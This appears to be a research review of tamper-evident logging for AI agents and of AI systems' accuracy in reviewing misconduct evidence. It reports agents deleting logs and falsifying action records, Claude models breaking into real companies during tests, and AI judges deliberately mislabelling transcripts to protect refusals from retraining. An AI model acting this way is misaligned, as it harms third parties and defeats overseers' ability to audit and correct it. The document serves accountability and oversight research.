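| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| Entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

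Changing any entry changes the root. Suppose an investigator has the root from a newspaper and the company shows her entry 3. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company also gives her three hashes, D, AB and EFGH. She hashes the entry to get C, then combines C with D to get CD, AB with CD to get ABCD, and ABCD with EFGH to get the root. If her result matches the root in the newspaper, the entry was in the log when the company published the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it shows her only hashes computed from the other seven entries, not the entries themselves.

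In the Hugging Face case, if OpenAI had published a root in July, with each thought as a separate entry, it could have released such a proof with each of the thirty extracts it let the investigators quote. Any reader could then have checked that the wording was the same as in July, which would not have been possible for a paraphrase.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log only adds entries to an older one. Suppose the investigator recorded the root, ABCD, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the company gives her the new root and one other hash, EFGH. She combines ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with the new root. If somebody has edited entry 3 since then, the left half of the new tree will be different and the roots will not match. The company would have to break the hash function to find a substitute for EFGH that made them match.

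Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tree-based logs of this kind in 2009. According to *Right to History* (2026), they needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, specified it in RFC 6962 and later RFC 9162. The specifications settle details that a home-made tree can easily get wrong. For example, they add one prefix to entries and a different one to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. An operator could still show different people different roots, and the next section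 explains how outside witnesses detect that.

### Agents that can reach their own logs

These methods depend on the logger being separate from the system it monitors. If an agent writes its own log and holds the signing keys, it can chain and sign a false entry as easily as a true one. In July, agents deleted local log files but could not reach the transcripts in OpenAI's separate logging system. Much agent software has no such separation.

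*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four popular open-source assistants and reports that most agents log to a simple text file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. In one test, an attacker who could only send chat messages tried to get each agent to tamper with its log. This worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed on Nanobot. The researchers monitored each machine from its operating system, so they did not have to rely on the agent's account of what it had done. An agent that prefers a clean record, as some did in July, could presumably make the same edit without an attacker.

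Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the program running the agent write to the log, and keeping the log in append-only or tamper-evident storage. Linux has an append-only setting for files, but an administrator can switch it off, so it would have been a weak barrier on the servers where the July agents had administrator access.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks for developers to see whether they kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the program that runs the model's tools and writes down what happened. None did. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote. Language models did the audit, but models from two vendors agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither vendor's model found a framework that passed.

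*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks protection on a four-step scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Signing ranks highest because people can check a signed log without the original system. The scale can mislead, however, because a log that the agent signs with its own key reaches the highest level but is worse evidence against the agent than an unsigned hash chain on a server the agent cannot reach.

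This objection applies to *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a log format proposed to the IETF. It specifies a hash chain with optional signatures made with the agent's own key. These would stop a storage company from altering entries unnoticed, but they would not stop the agent from doing so. The March version recommends but does not require that implementers store a final hash of each session in a separate append-only system. The August revision keeps the chain and the optional signatures. In another draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent cannot forge them. This is an improvement, but if the platform belongs to the agent's developer, the signer has an interest in what the log shows.

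Standardisation is at an early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a 2026 IETF proposal for a meeting on agent records, sets aside 45 minutes to discuss the charter of a possible working group.

Other recent designs move the log away from the agent. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a service on a different machine decides whether to allow each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. The agent's machine holds no keys. The service also reports its latest hash so that operators can store it elsewhere, because someone with enough access could rewrite the whole table, and only an external copy can reveal that. *Right to History* proposes a Merkle log of agents' actions at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines a signed package of each session with a Merkle log and a trusted timestamp.

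Nian and colleagues found that checking and recording each action before it ran took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose its next step.

### What tamper evidence costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues give the most detailed measurements. Their recorder describes each action under eight headings: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the agent had read, which versions of the code were in use, and which other agent requested it. The recorder puts the contents in separate storage, where it can encrypt them, and puts their hashes in the log. This lets an operator disclose three events out of a thousand, or delete personal data without breaking the hash chain.

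The recorder links events in a hash chain and groups every hundred events into a Merkle tree. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous result and stores the new hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single operator can rewrite it. The researchers added these layers one at a time and logged 10,000 simulated actions with each version.

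| Version | Median time per event (microseconds) | Slowest 1% of events take at least | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured events | 6.0 | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With blockchain | 47.6 | 30 ms | 512 |

The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to the plain log. They describe the increase as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures are totals. The occasional 30-millisecond delay comes from preparing a blockchain transaction after every hundredth event, which a real system could do in the background. Five real coding runs showed the same pattern, though they contained only 38 events in total. These delays are too small to explain why so few agents have tamper-evident logs.

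In the tampering test, the Merkle trees also revealed changes to the last entry, which the chain had not detected. They can do this only if the attacker can't replace the stored tree as well. After a break-in, the researchers rely on a root already stored on the blockchain or a copy of the log on another machine.

They list several other limits. The recorder misses any action that bypasses it. Entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine may be false. If the stored contents disappear, the published root proves only that a log once existed. An operator can also delay publishing a root so that it can still change the entries, unless somebody watches for late roots.

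The recorder also deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning, because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. This is reasonable for a dispute over who authorised a payment, but it is a serious loss for records of misconduct. The agents' reasoning was the main evidence of why they attacked Hugging Face.

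*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) focuses more on the people around the model. Its design has three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors search them. Besides training runs and changes of settings, the log includes human decisions such as approvals and waivers, with a name and a reason for each. In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version was live and who had approved it. Recording these decisions helps establish misconduct, which depends on what somebody had authorised.

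Ojewale and colleagues' working version is a small Python library that writes a hash-chained text file. A checking function replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. A chain with its last fifty entries missing passes this check, as does one that the custodian has rewritten from the beginning, so the paper is wrong to say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their broader design lets the operator publish hashes through an outside service, which would fix both problems if done often enough. They describe the overhead as modest without reporting a measurement, though the figures from the flight recorder suggest they are right.

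### Is a blockchain worth it?

The flight recorder's fees depend on how often it publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing 100,000 events in batches of a hundred would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. At one event per second, batches of that size leave up to 100 seconds of entries unprotected at any time. Batches of ten would cut that to ten seconds but raise the fees to $22.95 and $68,850, respectively. The estimates combine processing costs from a test network with assumed prices, so the real fees could be quite different.

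One cheaper option is a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the current time under the RFC 3161 standard. Another is a public transparency log, which adds the hash to its own Merkle tree. An auditor can also keep the email in which the hash arrived. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain, but accepts that timestamping services and transparency logs may provide similar properties under different trust assumptions.

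The best argument for a blockchain is that it can help in disputes between strangers. If one company's agent damages another company's systems, the two companies may never have agreed on an auditor or timestamping authority they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain avoids the need for such an agreement. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamp or transparency log may be better for partners who already share an auditor. Their experiments did not include any of these alternatives.

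Even between strangers, the advantage of a blockchain seems small. The verifier still has to learn from somewhere else which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise a dishonest operator could publish two histories from two accounts and later reveal the one it preferred. The operator must also hand over the entries and proofs. Hugging Face and OpenAI had no agreed intermediary in July, but if each had been sending hashes to a reputable timestamping authority, a sceptic would have had to believe that the authority had conspired with one of them before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Sending the same 32-byte hash to two or three unrelated recipients makes that even less plausible and takes almost no extra effort.

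### Faithful copies of false entries

Dai and colleagues tested whether a chain makes a log truthful. They added one to aider, a coding tool, and made the tool falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody had changed the log after the tool wrote it. For the same reason, a perfect chain over the July transcripts would have preserved the 96 that contained altered records of actions exactly as the agents had left them.

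Moving the log to another machine helps only if that machine receives true information. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the harness, with a hash chain and a public timestamp on its latest entry. They then had the harness alter the output of failing software tests before it reached the model, so that the tests appeared to pass. The outside log of the model's messages recorded the false output, and the chain and timestamp protected that record. An AI system that read this log as evidence accepted the false output as true.

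The outside log also recorded each test's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to show whether it succeeded. The harness had not changed those codes, so they exposed the lie in all 11 runs that had a failing result to hide.

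## How can outsiders tell that nothing was left out?

Dai and colleagues caught the harness's false reports because it had left the exit codes untouched. An investigator who suspects that a log is missing entries needs a second source like this even more. She can examine an altered entry and see that its hash no longer matches, but a missing entry leaves her nothing to examine, and the rest of the log can still be valid.

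Auditors test whether recorded events happened (occurrence) separately from whether all events were recorded (completeness), and Zhao applies this distinction to AI agents. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the log and looks for evidence of them elsewhere. To test completeness, she starts with an event and looks for it in the log, so she needs a way to learn about events that doesn't depend on the log.

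A company, or an agent with enough access, can cut entries from the end of a log, show different versions to different people, withhold a whole log, or never log an event. Cryptography works well against cut entries and conflicting versions, less well against withheld logs, and hardly at all against unlogged events.

### Entries cut from the end

Numbering the entries is the simplest precaution. If the log on the broker's file server has entries 1, 2 and 4, anyone can see that 3 is missing. But if somebody deletes both 3 and 4, the remaining numbers show no gap. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, points out that a counter on each entry constrains only the entries the custodian kept. A reader also needs to know the total number of entries and where that total came from.

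Checkpoints can show outsiders how many entries a log should contain. Suppose the broker sends an outside auditor a signed checkpoint every five minutes, whether or not anything has happened. The 14:10 checkpoint records four entries, so a log that later ends at entry 2 is missing two. Because the schedule is fixed, the auditor can notice when a checkpoint is missing. If the broker sent checkpoints only when it had something to report, it could withhold one, along with the entries it covered, without the auditor noticing. A late checkpoint may have an innocent cause, such as a network failure, but the auditor can ask about it the same day.

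This works only if the auditor watches the schedule. Like published hashes, it also can't show that somebody deleted an entry before the next checkpoint.

The August revision of Sharif's agent log format, still an IETF draft, applies the same idea to single runs. Each run should end with a closing record that gives the number of entries, and monitoring software should flag any run that ends without one. After a crash, the agent has to add an entry documenting the gap. However, an agent that writes its own closing record can count only the entries it kept. The draft accepts that this makes self-recording weaker evidence.

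### Two versions of one log

A company can also sign two checkpoints. Suppose an insurance regulator and a journalist both ask the broker for its log. The broker gives the regulator the true version, because lying to a regulator is risky, and gives the journalist a version with one word changed. (The roots below are invented and shortened.)

| | Regulator's copy | Journalist's copy |
|---|---|---|
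| Entry 1,003 | 14:07, delete claim file | 14:07, open claim file |
| Number of entries | 1,004 | 1,004 |
| Root | a41f | 09d3 |
| Broker's signature | Valid | Valid |

Each copy has a valid Merkle tree and a correct proof that it extends Monday's log of 1,000 entries, so the regulator and the journalist can each run every check on their own copy and find nothing wrong. Engineers call showing different people conflicting versions of a log equivocation, or a split view.

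The easiest defence is for readers to compare checkpoints. If the journalist reads her root to the regulator over the phone, they can learn within a minute, without revealing any entries, that the broker has signed two different logs of the same size. If their checkpoints are of different sizes, they can ask the broker for a consistency proof, which it cannot produce for conflicting logs. Software can also attach checkpoints to messages that readers already exchange, one of several methods in a survey by A-SIT, an Austrian information security centre. But the journalist and the regulator may not know about each other, and the regulator may have a duty of confidentiality.

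A witness compares checkpoints for readers who never meet. transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes witnesses as the parties who check that a supposedly append-only log really is append-only. In this example, the witness countersigned Monday's checkpoint. On Tuesday, the broker sends it the checkpoint with root a41f and a proof that the new log extends Monday's. The witness checks the proof, countersigns the new checkpoint and stores a41f.

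If the broker then submits 09d3, the witness finds two roots for the same 1,004 entries and refuses to sign. The witness also now has two contradictory statements signed by the broker. It can publish them so that anyone can verify the deception by checking the signatures. Adding more entries to the false log first would not help the broker, because it still could not prove that the longer log extends a41f.

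The broker might instead withhold the false checkpoint from the witness. The journalist's copy would then have no countersignature, but she would notice the problem only if she knew to require one.

Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only the latest checkpoint of each log. They never need access to the entries, so a company can use one without disclosing anything confidential. For the same reason, a witness cannot be used to check whether the entries are true or whether any are missing.

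A single witness could take a bribe or go offline, so the specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of countersignatures. The quorum must be large enough that two conflicting versions can't both reach it through honest witnesses alone. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, the broker can show one version to two witnesses and another version to two others, and all four will have behaved honestly. With a quorum of three, the two versions need six countersignatures, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness would not do. With a quorum of four, the broker needs at least three dishonest witnesses.

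Readers also have to choose from the same group of witnesses. In the extreme case, described in a post on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that develops transparency logs, two readers trust entirely different witnesses, and a log shows each set of witnesses a different tree without anyone noticing. A witness's countersignature means only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that witness, according to another Sigsum post.

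### Logs that nobody hands over

A company can keep excellent logs of ten agents but give an investigator the logs of only nine. One remedy is for the company to register every run with an outside service when it starts and add a hash of the transcript when it ends. The investigator then knows how many transcripts to expect and can check each one against its hash. If the company says a transcript has expired, she still knows that it existed. With such a list, the METR investigators would have known immediately how incomplete their first set of transcripts was.

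Sharif's draft offers a partial remedy. When an agent splits its work into parallel runs, the original run's log must name each new run, so if a new run's log is missing, the original log still refers to it.

Both remedies work only if the company registers or names the runs it later wants to hide. A cloud provider's bill offers a rough check on this. If a company registered nine runs but paid for the computing time of ten, it may have left one out.

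### How browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency is the most successful system so far for dealing with events that never reach a log. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Browsers trust many of these companies, so a mistake or break-in at any one of them could let a criminal impersonate almost any website.

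An authority that has issued a bad certificate has little reason to publicise it, but browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack proof of submission to public logs. When the authority submits a certificate, each log returns this proof as a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. An unlogged certificate is therefore of little use to a criminal, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

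In 2015 Chrome required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, a premium type. On 14 September that year, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary Extended Validation certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorised. Google found it in the public logs. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that the certificate came from internal testing at Symantec and was valid for only one day.

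Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first count had missed more than 99% of the certificates it eventually reported.

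Symantec may not have been hiding anything. Sleevi complained that the company could not work out the extent of its own problem, even after a warning and an audit. The public logs covered only some of its certificates, but that was enough to show that its count was wrong. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 on.

### No receipt, no effect

The same rule would suit some of AI agents' actions. A bank could refuse an agent's payment, or a cloud provider could refuse to delete a database, unless the request came with a receipt from a log. Zhao recommends a similar check for email, in which the mail gateway confirms before delivery that a person has approved the message.

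Rejecting unlogged actions works only if someone other than the agent can refuse them. An agent can read a customer's file, plan a deception in its reasoning or run a command on its own machine without asking anyone. The broker could set up its file server to reject unlogged deletions, but the broker or an agent with administrator access could also switch that rule off. The rule also wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face once they were running commands on its servers, because an intruder who controls a server can bypass its checks.

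Browser makers could also require every certificate authority to log its certificates, because there are only a few of them and a certificate that Chrome rejects is nearly useless. Nobody has comparable power over the many services that agents use. A service that turned away unlogged agents would probably lose customers to one that accepted them.

Delay is also a bigger problem for agents than for websites. A website uses a certificate for weeks or months, so waiting a few seconds for it to be issued hardly matters. An agent may take thousands of actions in a run, and waiting for several witnesses to countersign each one could make it too slow to be useful. Certificate Transparency avoids much of the wait by accepting a log's promise to add the certificate, which others can check later. Agents could do the same for routine actions and wait for full proof of logging only before the few actions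 that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

The most serious difference is confidentiality. Google recognised the bad certificate because it could read the log and knew which certificates it had ordered. Companies will mostly want to publish only hashes of their agents' actions, and nobody can recognise misconduct from a hash.

### Where the SCITT standards stand

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has generalised the design of Certificate Transparency. Its main standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), came out in June 2026. Under this standard, a company signs a statement about a product, such as a piece of software, and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify without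 contacting the service again. The service must show everyone the same sequence of statements, but the standard doesn't specify how. If a document is sensitive, the company can register its hash instead.

Two companion standards followed the same summer, according to slides from the group's July meeting (IETF, 2026): RFC 9942, on the format of receipts, and RFC 9995, on signing a hash in place of a document. A standard interface for submitting statements has passed review and is with the RFC editor. It lets a service either return the receipt at once or give an address for collecting it later, which would help with the delay problem. The IETF's steering group is due to consider another receipt format on 17 December.

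The group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, also has 39 related documents, about fifteen of them on AI agents. These are proposals from individuals that the group has not adopted. In July the group was still discussing its own future, and one participant suggested leaving the content of agent records to the proposed AUDIT group. Standard receipts for agents' logs are therefore nearly available, but each company still has to decide what its logs should contain.

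SCITT also does not compel anyone to register statements. According to the architecture, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". This is true for the statements issuers register, but withheld statements are harder to address.

### Comparing a log with somebody else's

Where nobody can make logging compulsory, an outsider can compare the log with someone else's record of the same events. A company's network equipment can record which addresses an agent connected to and when, though usually not what it sent if the connection was encrypted. A cloud provider can record the commands it received from the company's account. Whoever was at the other end of the connection can record what arrived, as Hugging Face did in July.

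Zhao works through an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor narrows this claim to emails with attachments in March and compares the logs kept by the agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway. Every external email must pass through the gateway, so the gateway's log can reveal emails that the agent left out of its own log. On 6 March, the gateway delivered an email to a press address, but the approval log contains no approval for it. If the approval log is complete for the relevant period, this email refutes the firm's claim, even if other records are missing. Confirming the claim would require a complete gateway log for March and a matching approval for every email in it. The auditor cannot reach a verdict on another email because the firm lost an hour of the approval log while moving it to new storage.

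Entries can also lack necessary detail, so Nian and colleagues measure detail separately from coverage. A log that records a database call, but not the query or the data returned, has good coverage but poor detail. Matching is easier if both sides record the same identifier for each action, and another IETF draft proposes passing this kind of context from system to system.

Doğru describes an automatic check for a gateway, a program that sits between an agent and a database and records each access. The check compares the gateway's records with the database's own activity counters. If a counter goes backwards, the check fails for the whole period, so an intruder who resets the counters triggers an error instead of a clean report.

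Mismatches need careful interpretation. In one test, the software reported that somebody had bypassed the gateway because a record's timestamp fell three seconds outside a two-hour period. The draft now classes such cases as undecided. A clean result doesn't prove that every query was logged, because the method matches records by database table. If one query to the customer table was logged, the method can miss any number of unlogged queries to that table.

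The draft also concedes that a company running both the gateway and the database can suppress both accounts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the services an agent calls do the recording. Each service would sign a short account of the call, with hashes of what it received and returned. It would encrypt the account so that only the agent's owner could read it, and publish the result in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it would hold the signing keys, so they could not forge these accounts.

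Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no services leaves no trace in this system, that services might collude with the company running the agent, and that services currently have no reason to take part. The encryption also limits the system's use for public accountability. The system helps a customer check on a company that runs an agent for them, but if the agent's owner has something to hide, outsiders still depend on the owner to decrypt the evidence.

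### What a clean sample proves

Software can compare two records in full if their entries match neatly. If an investigator has to work out each match herself, she can check a random sample instead.

Suppose she draws n events at random from an independent record and finds all of them in the company's log. Let p be the share of events missing from the log. Each event has a chance of 1 − p of being there, so the chance of finding all n is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

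(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the investigator finds all 100 sampled events, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all events are missing. Lowering that bound to 1% takes a sample of about 300. The rule applies only when nothing in the sample is missing, so it does not fit METR's tracing of 100 messages, some of which had no match. One missing event out of 100 raises the bound to about 4.7%.

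If a million events took place, three per cent means that up to 30,000 of them could be missing. A random sample is also unlikely to catch a small, targeted deletion. If somebody removed only the ten entries that recorded a break-in, a sample of 100 from a million events would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of them. It makes more sense to check every deletion, payment and login in the second record, and to sample only the routine events.

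The calculation works only if the known events are representative of everything the log should contain. Checking a hundred emails from a mail gateway does not show whether the log recorded the commands an agent ran on its own machine. The events should also come from the whole period, since logs often lose entries in blocks, and a check of a hundred emails from one afternoon could miss an outage the next morning. The company should not choose the events, because it could avoid the ones it had removed from the log.

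Even a well-drawn sample can include only events that left a trace somewhere else. An agent hiding something would try to leave no trace in either record, so the missing share could be far above 3% for the events that matter most.

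## How accurately do AI systems find and summarise evidence of misconduct?

Even a complete log is of little use until somebody reads it. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its Claude models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By the day after the review began, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

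Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to run the search, which missed a batch of transcripts. The company noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the batch, from January. All four incidents took place in hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

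| Model | What it did | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted a user account | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used login details leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | July |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down, then stopped | July |
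| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by mistake, tried eight times to abandon the task, and broke into a third party's machine | August |

It seems the January transcript was missed because the search did not include it, so testing how well the AI read the other 141,006 transcripts would not have revealed the problem. Comparing those transcripts with an independent list of every test run might have revealed it.

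### Two filters in a row

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

A case must pass both stages to be found. If the first stage catches 95% of the real cases and the second catches 90% of those, the search finds 85.5% of them (0.95 × 0.90). Improving the AI reader in the second stage cannot recover the 5% that the first stage discarded. In Anthropic's search, Claude never read the other 472 million transcripts.

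The first filter was sensible for this question, because an agent can hardly attack a company over the internet without an address appearing in its transcript. But an agent could fake its results inside a sealed environment without mentioning an address, so the clean result is only weak evidence that no misconduct happened offline.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a very small sample. A search that missed half of all cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the share missed is 53%. These incidents were also easier to find, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan and all four came from one company's exercises.

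Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not help much either. The four known incidents involved only seven runs, and if someone read 3,000 transcripts and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow for up to 472,000 transcripts of serious incidents among the 472 million.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The transcripts were easier to find than to explain. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test setup more than the models. According to Anthropic, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that the models had stated this belief in their reasoning.

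Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) also identified two faults in the models themselves. The full assessment in September calls them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify carrying on) and recklessness. Anthropic also wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly.

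In one of the tests behind the revision, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

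Anthropic also used resampling, which meant editing what Mythos 5 had just seen at chosen points in the transcript and restarting it from there. When the edits added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, it went on to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. This is good evidence that the belief it kept writing down did not decide its actions.

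A third method was to pause a transcript and ask the model a question. The answers depended heavily on the wording. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% without that description. Opus 4.7 answered in 75% of samples that it was authorised to attack the real company, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that nobody had. An investigator who asked only the first question would have been misled.

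The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model internally represented them as real. Such tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic treats this result as weak support.

Resampling also undermined one of the more hopeful findings in the July report. The internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company, and Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript, though accurate, recorded a fairly lucky outcome.

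Language models did much of the grading in these experiments, and people could not check every verdict. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, which makes sense. A grader that misses a fifth of harmful actions will make both rates too low, but will usually still show which condition produced more. More surprisingly, the company still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, on the grounds that researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience did not prevent the mistake in July. Written reasoning can mislead automated readers too. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor treated a model's conduct as harmless because of the model's own reasoning.

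The July report also omitted that Opus 4.7 deleted a user account, a fact that matters to the victim. It did mention that the model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Either the first readers missed the deletion or the writers left it out.

### What summaries lose

Controlled evidence on AI summaries has to come from outside AI misconduct. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, looking for claims that had become broader. For example, a summary might turn "most participants improved" into "the treatment works", a past result into a present-tense fact, or a finding into a recommendation.

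DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of the texts they summarised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For the medical articles, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in summaries by human experts. Overall, asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request for a summary.

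Claude models' summaries of abstracts, however, were not significantly broader than the originals. Lowering a model's temperature from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

Some of these changes are harmless, since a present-tense verb does not always mislead readers. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so the percentages may not describe current models. But they found that the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away.

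Summaries that broaden their sources' claims would do particular damage to a record of misconduct. METR's investigators found altered records of actions in about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts, and every case was a small, obvious test. A summary that said "OpenAI's agents falsify their transcripts" would contain no invented fact but would describe something much worse. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) includes a summary of the Claude incidents labelled "AI generated". It mentions "a temporary halt in AI training", but Anthropic had paused only its higher-risk training environments. The mistake may have come from a news story that the AI was summarising, and a single example proves little, but Peters and Chin-Yee counted missing qualifiers of just this kind.

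Answering questions about the news is a harder test, because the assistant has to find its sources as well as summarise them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%).

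Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30 to 37%. Results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A new AI incident is much more like the earthquake, because figures change daily and several companies give their own accounts.

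The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for readers, using answers they generated in May and June 2025. In the BBC's own comparison with an earlier round, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. More recent results are mixed. In August 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same week, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation about false claims, even after Full Fact had published articles on those claims.

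### When the judge cares about the verdict

These studies mostly concern carelessness. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI judge would knowingly give a wrong answer. The judge read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the right label was "non-compliant".

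The researchers changed one sentence about how the label would be used. In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way, so an honest label would discourage refusals. With this version, each Claude judge gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of its 90 readings. In the reversed version, an honest label would not discourage refusals, and the error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 85.6% to 16.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the stated use of the label must have caused most of the difference.

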